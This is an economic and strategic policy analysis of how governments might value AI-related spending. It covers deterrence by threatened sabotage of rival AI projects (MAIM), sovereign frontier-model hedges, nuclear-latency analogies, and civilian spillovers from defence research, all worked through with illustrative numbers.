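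Poor visibility also produces false alarms. Suppose a rival begins a real bid for dominance in 4 percent of years, and an intelligence service detects 90 percent of these bids but wrongly reports a bid in 10 percent of the other years. The service would raise a correct alarm in 3.6 percent of years and a false one in 9.6 percent, so only 27 percent of its alarms would be real. Mazarr and RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that the danger comes from bad intelligence, but they still have to show that a declared readiness to attack reduces it.

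### Whether sabotage would work

Frontier AI looks vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They think protecting all this would take so much time and effort that a developer would fall behind its competitors.

The critics mostly question how long the damage would last. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere. Abecassis writes that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but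 more slowly. He admits that the sample is limited. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Fear of retaliation may also stop a government from sabotaging a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might deter China from sabotaging an American project. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who cite the same kind of American threat as proof that ambiguous red lines work. A threat that deters attacks on the power grid may also deter attacks on data centers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends strengthening this deterrent by committing the United States to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure. It proposes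 a detailed classified plan and a deliberately vaguer public statement. More convincing commitments would make China's threat to sabotage American projects, its side of MAIM, less credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A war over something other than AI could also change norms quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Delaney observes that attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

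### Whether the threat would make anyone hold back

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised the most damaging objection, which is that a state threatened with sabotage may as well pursue superintelligence anyway. Giving up the bid would end its program, just as sabotage would.

Suppose a country's ordinary AI industry is worth $5 trillion, and sole possession of superintelligence would be worth another $20 trillion. If a rival's sabotage has a 90 percent chance of success but would destroy only the country's bid for superintelligence, the country can expect $7 trillion from trying, less the cost of the bid, and $5 trillion from holding back. If successful sabotage would destroy the ordinary industry as well, trying is worth a tenth of $25 trillion, or $2.5 trillion, so the country does better to hold back. Even then, the threat deters only if sabotage works more than 80 percent of the time.

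So the threat must endanger something that the rival keeps if it complies. Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is to tie sabotage to especially risky methods, such as recursion, and leave other AI work alone, so that a country that complied would keep its ordinary industry. But this requires an observable boundary between permitted and forbidden research, so it depends on solving the problem of red lines. Abecassis thinks the threat would also have to extend beyond the AI project to be strong enough. That would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment and increase the risk of escalation.

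Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to divert resources into protecting its project, might choose safer methods, and would reveal its hostile intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. These may be real benefits, but they come from slowing a rival and learning about it when the threat has failed to stop it from racing.

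Models from 2026 give the threat little support. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzed the United States and China as players in a game. Both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The rivalry got worse when Root added powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. MAIM's proponents hope that fear of sabotage will prevent both the race and the sabotage, but Root's basic game has no such restraint. He found that cooperation could become possible once the players also faced accumulating shared risks, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

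### Moving the red line earlier

Abecassis would keep the threat but place the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Other countries can monitor factories and data centers far more easily than research methods, and they would have more time to respond. The threat would then aim to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether, rather than to deter a dangerous final step.

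He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also make compliance less attractive to the country under threat. If the line forbids only recursion, the country in the example can comply and keep its $5 trillion industry. A line that forbids large data centers is easier to monitor, but complying with it might cost the country $3 trillion of that. Holding back would then be worth only $2 trillion, and sabotage would have to succeed more than 92 percent of the time to deter.

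### Hardening one's own data centers

Under MAIM, better protection for data centers, normally a pure gain in security, can be a provocation because it takes away the rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja advise countries not to harden AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

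Two RAND proposals recommend the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry resilient. Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, while hiding, dispersing and defending their own so that an attack would not be worthwhile. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium."

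The disagreement depends partly on timing. If an attack on a data center has a 60 percent chance of success today but only a 20 percent chance once new defenses are finished in two years, a frightened rival has a reason to attack during construction. That reason weakens once the defenses are complete, but a rival that still expected to be dominated might turn to heavier weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

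Leaving AI projects exposed is also risky, because weak security helps thieves as well as foreign governments, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves worry about terrorists and other rogue actors obtaining capable AI. Delaney describes a possible compromise for people who favor MAIM, in which companies would not pursue the highest of the five security levels and would build data centers far from cities and military sites so that an attack would kill fewer people. Someone who wanted the United States to race would instead favor hardening the data centers and threatening severe retaliation. An analyst therefore cannot say whether hardening adds to national security without knowing which strategy the government is following.

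### Pricing a capacity to sabotage

The capacity to sabotage has value only if the threat changes the rival's plans or an attack buys useful time. Adapting the appraisal formula gives

yearly value = (b0 − b1)·H + b1·s·T − E

Here b0 is the yearly chance that a rival bids for dominance without the threat, b1 is the yearly chance with it, and H is the expected harm from an unopposed bid. s is the chance that the owner detects a bid and delays it, and T is the value of the delay. E is the expected harm from wars that the owner's attacks start, including attacks made in error.

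In a hypothetical example, the threat lowers the chance of a bid from 5 to 4 percent a year, and an unopposed bid would do $2 trillion of harm. The owner detects 90 percent of bids. Half of its attacks succeed, and each success causes a delay worth $800 billion. Each attack also has a 5 percent chance of starting a $5 trillion war, an expected cost of $250 billion. The result depends heavily on how often the owner's intelligence service raises a false alarm in years without a bid.

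| Yearly value | False alarms in 1% of years without a bid | False alarms in 10% of years without a bid |
|---|---|---|
| Bids deterred | $20.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Time bought by attacks | $14.4 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Expected cost of wars | −$11.4 billion | −$33.0 billion |
| Total before program costs | $23.0 billion | $1.4 billion |

Even the $1.4 billion is too high. With the less accurate service, only 27 percent of alarms are real, so acting on one brings an expected $109 billion of useful delay at an expected cost of $250 billion. A sensible government would not attack, and a rival that understood this would not be deterred. With the more accurate service, 79 percent of alarms are real and the expected value of the delay rises to about $316 billion, so the threat is credible. In this case, better intelligence is worth more than $20 billion a year without any improvement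 in the means of sabotage.

The value of a delay depends on what the owner can do with the extra time. Six months could be decisive for a country four months behind its rival and nearly useless for one five years behind. A delay meant to improve safety has value only if researchers use it to make AI more controllable. An analyst would also need to know how quickly the rival could recover and how long the owner would keep its access to the rival's systems.

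Delaney has put rough probabilities on the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. He multiplies these to get about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But his second step already includes the six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. A budget analyst should count a delay caused by attacks as value from use, and a bid abandoned under threat as value from deterrence.

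The threat is also meant to be mutual. A leading country that accepted MAIM would slow its own most advanced work, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States might not want to give up a possible bid for dominance. An appraisal would have to subtract the benefits the country lost or postponed, and add the value of avoiding any accidents that faster work would have caused.

Finally, the analyst has to decide how much new spending adds to the existing threat. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and that military cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centers. If a rival already expects this, b0 includes the effect of the existing threat, and the analyst should credit a new program only with lowering the chance of a bid further.

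## AI investment as a hedge against an uncertain future

A government that cannot deter a rival or sabotage the rival's AI projects can still hedge against a future it fears. Unlike a deterrent, a hedge works even if no rival knows about it. A country that secretly stored two years' supply of AI chips would be as safe from an embargo as one that announced its stockpile.

Suppose a country faces a 10 percent chance each year that foreign companies will stop serving it, and a domestic substitute would save it $40 billion in such a year. The substitute is then worth an average of $4 billion a year. This calculation leaves out rivals' beliefs, which are the hardest part of valuing a deterrent, but it still depends on an estimate of the 10 percent chance.

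### Option value

A government can usually wait, or make a small investment now that lets it act faster later, instead of buying the whole hedge today or going without. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until the government knows more.

Suppose a system costs $10 billion, and the country has a 50 percent chance of needing it. The system is worth $18 billion if it is needed and nothing otherwise. Its average value is therefore $9 billion, so building it now loses $1 billion on average. A government that can wait until it knows whether it needs the system will build only if it does, so it gains $8 billion half the time, or $4 billion on average.

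The gain from waiting depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If the system were worth $12 billion in one case and $6 billion in the other, the average would still be $9 billion, but waiting would gain only $1 billion. Waiting also has less of an advantage when the investment can be partly reversed. If the government could resell an unneeded system for $8 billion, building now would gain $3 billion on average, only $1 billion less than waiting.

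A long construction time makes it riskier to wait without preparing, and makes preparation more valuable. Suppose the system takes three years to build, and each year without it costs $2 billion once the need arises. This delay reduces the average gain from waiting from $4 billion to $1 billion. Having a site, a power connection and a trained team ready might cut the construction time to one year. That would save $4 billion if the need arose, so this preparation is worth up to $2 billion today. If construction took only two years to begin with, the same preparation would be worth half as much.

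### Building a frontier model now or later

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, because of domestic worries about cybersecurity. Allied countries lost access as a side effect. In response, Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated in *The Moonshot* that it would cost a coalition such as the European Union, Canada and Australia about $500 billion over four years to build its own frontier model.

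| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, installed in data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, dividends and other payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing until the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Power supply and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

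Leicht warns that his computing figures might be off by a lot, though he trusts their order of magnitude. He also budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5 to $8 million a year each, but that comes to at most $4.8 billion over four years. The difference is only about 1 percent of his total.

He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, because chips would be scarcer, American companies would be less willing to sell access to their coding agents, and the US government would be more alert to the project. Reed (2026), who interviewed him, summarizes this as about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

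At that rate, a coalition that waits a year would pay $700 billion, but only if the project has proved necessary. If the probability of that is q, waiting has an expected cost of $700q billion, compared with a certain $500 billion for building now. Ignoring discounting and any harm from the delay, waiting is cheaper when q is below 500/700, or about 71 percent. A coalition that thought it would probably need the model might therefore still do better to wait. If the price instead rose within the year to $1 trillion, a figure Leicht also mentions, the threshold would drop to 50 percent.

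Waiting also means going without the model for an extra year if it does prove necessary. If that year would cost H, building now is better when

500 < q(700 + H)

| Harm from the extra year (H) | Building now is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| $300 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | 29% |
| $1.8 trillion | 20% |
| $4.3 trillion | 10% |

For a coalition that produces $25 trillion a year, a harm of $1 trillion is 4 percent of output. Two finance ministers could agree that q is 40 percent and still disagree about whether to build, because one thinks a cut-off would be a nuisance and the other expects a deep recession.

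H should include only the harm from the extra year. Leicht thinks the project would need about two years to deploy a frontier model even if things went well, so a cut-off next month would hurt the coalition on either schedule. The project might also fail. If its chance of success is 50 percent whenever it starts, starting early prevents the extra harm only half the time, and the condition becomes 500 < q(700 + H/2). With H at $1 trillion, the threshold for q rises from 29 to 42 percent.

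The rule assumes that the coalition will know after a year of waiting whether it needs the model. If it learns nothing in that year, it faces the same gamble at a price $200 billion higher.

Leicht points out that the treasuries would own the new company and could later sell part of it. If they could recover $100 billion from an unneeded project, the 71 percent threshold would fall to 67 percent. But the project would be unneeded mainly if American models stayed cheap and available, and investors might then pay little for a competitor. A successful project would also need more money. Leicht writes that reaching the frontier "helps for about three months," after which he expects that governments would have to subsidize the company until it can sell its products widely.

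He recommends first trying to trade allied chip equipment, factories and data centers for secure access to American models. He would turn to the project if Washington blocked such deals and political leaders were willing to pay. He doubts this will happen, because he expects politicians to recognize the need months too late. Under his own rule, the price was about $600 billion by December 2026.

### What smaller budgets buy

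Most governments are considering spending far less, under the name of sovereign AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests. A national language model is the most visible purchase of this kind.

The case for national models depends on two assumptions: that the best AI will become essential to economies and armies, and that the United States will not share it reliably. If both are true, Leicht argues, a country without its own frontier model could eventually struggle to refuse American demands for bases or natural resources. He regards every cheaper strategy as a bet that one of the assumptions is wrong.

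But the same argument counts against modest national models. Leicht thinks a company that stays a few months behind the frontier offers poor protection against this danger. If Washington restricts the best models, followers can no longer study or copy them and will fall further behind. If it doesn't, the country would do better to import them. This reasoning leaves out a likely middle case, in which a cut-off is partial or temporary and an older model can keep tax offices and hospitals running. Leicht accepts that followers are useful where frontier capabilities do not matter.

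*What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) asks how much bargaining power each purchase brings. Swiss universities trained a model called Apertus with more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers and released it openly in September 2025. Anyone can download it, so Switzerland cannot withhold it. Christoph would therefore count it as research or standard-setting.

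That test measures leverage, not hedge value. A hospital's backup generator gives it no leverage over the electricity company, but the hospital still needs it in a blackout. Apertus has a different weakness as a hedge, because Switzerland can also download other countries' open models. Leicht estimated in June 2026 that the best of these trailed the frontier by about four months. Switzerland's spending bought protection only to the extent that Apertus does something those models don't, or would remain available if they became unavailable.

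Christoph and Chatham House both discuss cheaper hedges, which protect against different things.

| Hedge | What it provides in a cut-off | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | A place to run open models and any others the country holds | Chips age, and a data center without skilled users is of little use |
| Trained staff | The ability to change suppliers and run systems without them | People leave, and their skills go out of date |
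| Supply-chain leverage | A way to make the cut-off costly for whoever orders it | Customers look for substitutes once a country uses it |
| Contracts for access | A second supplier, with data and software that the buyer can move | A foreign government can override a company's promise |

Contracts are probably the cheapest hedge. Christoph says that buying from several suppliers keeps open the option to switch at a fraction of the cost of building at home, provided that the buyer has tested switching. Suppose a second supplier adds $100 million a year to a government's costs. If there is a 5 percent yearly chance of a cut-off that would cost $5 billion, and the second supplier would prevent half of that loss, the second supplier is worth $125 million a year. It is worth nothing if both suppliers are American and Washington orders the cut-off, so the buyer has to know which kind of cut-off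 it fears.

Japan's experience shows the limits of leverage. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chemicals to South Korea, including photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to make chips. The restrictions cost the Japanese treasury nothing, but they pushed South Korea to find suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. In 2024 a Japanese state-backed fund bought the photoresist maker JSR for $6 billion. Christoph thinks the purchase added little to the control that export laws already gave Japan.

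A country can also commit to one superpower in return for privileged access, as the United Arab Emirates did when it became the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data center program. Chatham House calls this a bet rather than a hedge, because it works only if the superpower remains willing and able to provide that access. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) favors finding weak points in a country's supply chains, supporting open models, and using public purchasing and competition policy to reduce dependence on a few companies.

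Governments often defend these purchases by pointing to uses that nobody has thought of yet. Christoph accepts that some spending buys the option of such uses later, but adds that options have prices and expiry dates. He recommends investing in small stages, each with a limit on losses and a date on which ministers must renew or close it. The renewal date matters most for AI, because a model or chip that was a sensible reserve two years ago may no longer be worth its upkeep.

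### Nuclear latency

Some countries have for decades kept the ability to build a nuclear bomb quickly without having one, which is called nuclear latency. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, counted 33 countries that have at some point developed the means to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, the hardest step toward a bomb. Ten of them went on to build weapons, according to Lodgaard's review of the book.

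Nuclear latency can be a silent hedge for a country that might one day need a bomb, but leaders have also tried to use it to influence others. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of Fuhrmann's book, describes three ways it could deter an attack. A country can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, threaten to build one and use it, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. The first two threats take time to carry out, so the attacker may be able to prevent the punishment. Fuhrmann therefore expects deterrence to succeed only if the country can make bomb material and has a great deal at stake. For the first threat to work, the country must also convince others that it is not already racing to build a bomb.

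To test this, Fuhrmann used United Nations votes from 1946 to 2010 to measure how closely pairs of rivals agreed on foreign policy. After one rival acquired the technology, agreement rose by 8 to 12 percent if that country showed restraint and fell by 10 to 32 percent if it was racing for a bomb. Restrained countries also had fewer crises. Voting records are only an indirect sign of safety, though, and a researcher looking back may find it easier to tell restraint from racing than rivals did at the time.

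Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark studied different military and bargaining outcomes and reached a bleaker conclusion. The Rising Powers Initiative quotes their finding that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence." Fuhrmann objects that they did not separate the conditions under which latency should work from those under which it should fail. He and Sarah Kreps also found evidence of the danger in 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a country seriously considered a preventive attack on another's nuclear plants.

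Countries have sometimes used nuclear latency, the capacity to build a bomb they have not built, to win concessions. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) describes how Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2003 in return for relief from sanctions, and argues that such bargains are easiest when a country has just become able to make bomb material. It is hard to believe a country with less technology when it threatens to build a bomb, or one with more when it promises to stop.

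Iran was well past that point when war broke out in Gaza in October 2023, since it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, found that this capability brought Iran some early benefits. American officials held back partly because they feared that pressure would speed up the nuclear program, though they also wanted to avoid a regional war. That restraint weakened in early 2024, after Iran-backed groups killed Americans.

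Latency did much less to restrain Israel. Iranian officials threatened in 2024 to build a bomb if Israel attacked important targets, but Israel struck Iran that April and again in October. Iran had meanwhile begun secret research that could help it make a weapon. Brewer considers this research a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025. The United States joined that attack and bombed enrichment sites. A larger campaign followed in February 2026.

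Brewer concludes that Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions and still failed to deter an attack. Its conventional forces and allies were weak, and its nuclear program was advanced enough to alarm its enemies but vulnerable to attack. A new American president was also willing to approve the strikes. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), Fuhrmann still regards Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as well placed to benefit from latent deterrence, because few people suspect them of racing for a bomb. Iran's failure is weak evidence against that view, since all three are American allies. But American protection could also explain why nobody attacks them.

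An appraisal of the hedge has to subtract the expected cost of any attack it provokes. If a country has a 5 percent chance each year of needing its latent capability, which would then save it $200 billion, the hedge is worth $10 billion a year. But if having the capability adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a preventive attack costing $500 billion, the expected loss is also $10 billion a year, and the hedge has no net value.

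### Whether AI capacity can stay latent

Nuclear latency lasts because its ingredients remain useful. Uranium enriched today will still be usable decades from now, and a crude bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would still destroy a city. The technology is also slow to acquire. Only seven of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges succeeded, and on average they took 15 years to build a large plant.

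A government that trained a frontier model in January and locked it away would probably have an outdated model by the end of the year, although it might still do some fixed tasks well. The inputs for training a new model last longer. Land and power connections remain useful for decades and chips for several years, but researchers stay current only by working on current systems. An AI reserve therefore has to include a working laboratory, which looks much like the follower company that Leicht considers inadequate.

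Such a laboratory could still be worthwhile if it shortened the time needed to reach the frontier. If there is a 20 percent chance that a coalition will need its own frontier model in the next five years, and each year without one would then cost $1 trillion, saving a year has an expected value of $200 billion. A laboratory that costs $10 billion a year, including its computers, would cost $50 billion over the five years and break even by saving three months. If Leicht is right about hidden progress, it might save less time, because researchers outside the leading companies would no longer know which methods to copy.

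Holding computers in reserve costs less if people use them in the meantime. Under Leicht's plan, the project would take over government supercomputers that now serve scientists, so that it could start before its own data centers were ready. Scientists would keep using the machines until an emergency, and the loss from the hedge would be the research they could not do during it.

A country that wanted only a reserve might also struggle to convince others of this, because outsiders cannot easily tell what a data center is training. Inspectors can, by comparison, measure what an enrichment plant produces.

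Allies building a frontier model would be more likely to face export controls than air strikes, but the timing of the danger could resemble Iran's. Leicht expects Washington to dismiss the project at first and perhaps to stop chip sales once it began to succeed. He proposes that the coalition counter this by threatening to withhold the machines and materials that American chip companies need. He concedes that this would use up some of the allies' best leverage, which could otherwise help them secure access to American models.

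## Economic spillovers from defense research and AI procurement

A defense program can produce civilian benefits even if it deters nobody and never proves useful as a hedge. Its engineers may take their skills to civilian firms, and its inventions may end up in civilian products. Advocates of defense research often cite jet engines, radar, computers, GPS and the internet. These benefits count as spillovers in the appraisal formula. Economists know more about spillovers than about deterrence because they can track research spending and output in thousands of firms, but most of their evidence comes from technologies older than AI.

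### How military money reaches civilian firms

Research has large fixed costs, such as laboratories, test equipment and the time scientists need to learn a field. A military contract can cover some of these costs for a company's commercial work too. Suppose a commercial project would bring in $80 million but needs a $50 million laboratory and $50 million of other spending, so the company turns it down. If a defense contract has already paid for the laboratory, the project costs $50 million and makes a profit of $30 million.

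People carry knowledge out of defense programs when they change jobs. Militaries buy new devices early, at prices few civilians would pay, and the makers learn to produce them more cheaply. Published research also helps firms that never had a defense contract.

Economists call it crowding in when public spending raises private spending of the same kind, and crowding out when public spending displaces it, for instance because both draw on the same few specialists.

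Secrecy limits several of these benefits. Other firms can't build on classified results, and engineers who change jobs can't legally take those results with them. Specialized designs also limit spillovers. A coating that hides an aircraft from radar and a model trained to pick out tanks in infrared images both have few civilian uses, but a tool that finds errors in code is useful to almost any company that writes software.

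### Defense budgets and private research

Governments may direct defense research money to industries that are already growing or to those in decline, so simply comparing industries that get a lot of it with those that get little would be misleading. To avoid this problem, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, used changes in national defense budgets that had little to do with the state of any one industry. Their data cover 26 industries in 26 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, from 1987 to 2009. They also followed about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015.

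For each industry, they multiplied the country's total budget for defense research and development (R&D) by the share that industry would normally receive, based on American and French records. Suppose aerospace normally gets 40 percent of the money and textiles 1 percent. If a terrorist attack leads the government to add $10 billion to the budget, the method predicts an extra $4 billion for aerospace and $100 million for textiles, whatever the two industries actually get. Economists call this kind of predictor an instrument. If private research then grows faster in aerospace than in textiles, the defense money is the likely cause.

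Moretti and colleagues found that when government-funded R&D in an industry rose by 10 percent, companies there spent 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on R&D the following year, an effect known as crowding in. They estimate that about $3 billion of defense R&D in American aerospace in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of private R&D, or 64 cents for each dollar. Among the French firms they studied, 10 percent more public money raised a firm's own R&D spending by only 1.2 percent, but this still came to about 85 cents for each extra euro.

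Companies might have been preparing for weapons orders instead of responding to the research money. To check, Moretti and colleagues looked at defense spending other than R&D, such as equipment and military pay, and found no link with private R&D. That supports their interpretation, but it is also evidence against the idea that early purchases stimulate research. The reason may be that large military orders are usually for existing designs. An analyst should therefore not apply the 5 to 6 percent figure to the whole request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, most of which would buy drones, defenses and logistics.

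Extra private R&D is also a cost to the companies that pay for it. The wider economy benefits only if the research makes firms more productive, and the estimated effect on productivity is small. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American defense R&D rose from 0.45 percent of GDP to 0.60 percent by 2004. Moretti and colleagues calculate that this increase added about 0.005 percentage points to yearly productivity growth.

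By that estimate, extra spending of 0.15 percent of GDP raised output by roughly 0.005 percent, so each dollar returned about 3 cents a year and would take about 30 years to earn back. The true return may be higher, because the calculation covers a short period and includes only gains within the industry that did the research. But it also leaves out the cost of raising the money through taxes.

### Why nondefense research appears to pay more

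Research has found much larger returns from the rest of the federal science budget. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, revised December 2025) studied 257 large changes in the research budgets of five American agencies since 1947. They read budget documents, speeches and newspapers to learn why each change happened, and set aside the 46 that officials had made for short-term economic reasons, such as fighting a recession. They tracked productivity for up to 15 years after the remaining changes.

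Estimated returns on nondefense R&D range from 140 to 210 percent, meaning that one more dollar of R&D capital, the accumulated stock of past research, adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output every year. The stock loses about 16 percent of its value annually, so a government has to keep spending to maintain the benefit. The results for defense R&D were inconclusive.

What happened after the two kinds of budget increase helps to explain the difference.

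| After a budget increase | Nondefense R&D | Defense R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Use of each extra dollar at the peak | Up to 32 cents for basic research and 20 for applied research | Up to 66 cents for development |
| Private R&D capital, per dollar of added public R&D capital | Up by at most 20 cents | Up 85 cents after about five years, later down by as much as 88 cents |
| The other kind of public R&D capital | Defense down by up to 34 cents | Nondefense up by as much as 93 cents |
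| Business productivity | Higher after 8 to 15 years | Some gain between two and eight years, no reliable effect later |

Basic research produces knowledge that many industries can use, while development turns existing knowledge into a particular product. Agencies such as NASA also publicize their discoveries and help companies adopt them, but the Pentagon often has to keep its discoveries secret.

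Both studies found an increase in private R&D in the early years, although they seem to disagree about defense research because only one found a lasting benefit. Moretti and colleagues measured R&D spending one year later, so they would have missed the eventual decline that Fieldhouse and Mertens found.

The productivity gain in the OECD data is too small for the American data to detect. Moretti and colleagues put the yearly return on R&D at roughly 10 percent, which would mean that raising government R&D capital by 1 percent increases productivity by about 0.006 percent in the terms Fieldhouse and Mertens use. One of Fieldhouse and Mertens's 95 percent confidence intervals for defense R&D runs from −0.22 to 0.39 percent. That range includes zero, 0.006, and their main estimate for nondefense research, 0.11. A single country's history is therefore too short to show whether defense research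 raises productivity.

In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, the economics writer Matt Clancy suggests another explanation, which is that the defense measure in the OECD study may pick up some nondefense research because governments tend to raise funding for both together. The 93 cents in the table is consistent with this. If he is right, even the return of 3 cents on the dollar overstates what defense research contributes.

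The high estimate for nondefense research depends heavily on the late 1950s and early 1960s, when budgets changed most, and is much less certain without those years. It is also far above the 55 percent that *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) cites as a good estimate for private R&D. Even so, a government that cut nondefense research to pay for military AI could lose more in spillovers than it gained. The same paper found that recent efforts to reduce the federal deficit instead cut mostly defense research and largely spared the rest.

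### Wartime laboratories and the space race

The best case for large spillovers comes from the Second World War. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth about $7.4 billion in 2020 dollars. Using patent records, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that by 1970 American patenting in the technologies the office had supported was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain and France, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020).

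In the places and fields that got the most money, patenting surged during the war, fell back to its old level afterward, and then began a long rise. In communications and electronics, places with twice as many patents from the wartime program had 60 to 65 percent more manufacturing jobs in the 1970s. But growth was concentrated in counties that had already led in these fields before the war, so the program strengthened existing centers rather than creating new ones. Britain and France are also imperfect comparisons, because both came out of the war much poorer and France had spent four years under occupation.

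In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992 and found that NASA's spending had only modest economic effects. To separate the effect of the money from NASA's tendency to hire firms that were already good, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify what a space program required. They then searched patents for the American counties and industries that had been doing such work before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

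Space industries in those counties grew by 35 to 50 percent. In the American Economic Association interview *Technological spillovers* (2025), Whalley said each dollar of spending nevertheless raised output by only about 30 cents. Firms became larger but not much more productive, and other local industries and neighboring counties did not gain. Kantor's explanation is that the moon program combined existing ideas and sped up their development.

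Fieldhouse and Mertens reached a more favorable result for the same agency. When they used only changes in NASA's budget, national productivity still rose by about 0.2 percent, after a longer delay. Both findings could be right, because a comparison between counties misses knowledge that reaches every county alike, and national figures can't fully separate NASA's effects from those of everything else that happened in the 1960s. Whalley advises judging such a program by how much people value completing the mission. Florida State University (2026) quotes Kantor as saying the geopolitical benefits were real, and a deterrent is supposed to provide that kind of benefit.

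### Two Cold War computing programs

Averages don't show the large differences between programs. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) was a computer network that the US Air Force built in the 1950s to direct the defense against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent readings over telephone lines to control centers, where computers combined them into one picture and guided fighter aircraft toward intruders. Common estimates of its total cost range from $8 billion to $12 billion in 1964 dollars.

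SAGE was soon out of date as a defense because it could not stop missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, almost a year before the first SAGE center opened. The network never faced an attack, so nobody knows how well it would have worked against bombers or how much it deterred the Soviet Union from sending them.

SAGE's spillovers are easier to see. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed magnetic-core memory, which stores data in tiny magnetized rings, for the computer that became SAGE's prototype. Core memory was the standard main memory in computers until the 1970s. IBM built SAGE's computers, earned roughly half a billion dollars and learned to manufacture core memory in quantity. It then used its experience with SAGE to build an airline reservation system for American Airlines. The company that wrote SAGE's software trained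 thousands of people when hardly anyone knew how to program, and many of them left for civilian employers.

In 1983, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, began the Strategic Computing program to develop military AI, partly because Japan had announced a national effort to build intelligent computers. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the program over ten years. It wanted to demonstrate a driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

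The program did not come close to general machine intelligence. The driverless vehicle followed roads slowly and could be confused by shadows, and DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel computers that had relied on DARPA's support, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. DARPA officials later said that one AI planning tool, which the military used to schedule transport for the 1991 Gulf War, had repaid 30 years of the agency's AI funding. They were judging their own agency, and any such return came from using the tool rather than from deterrence.

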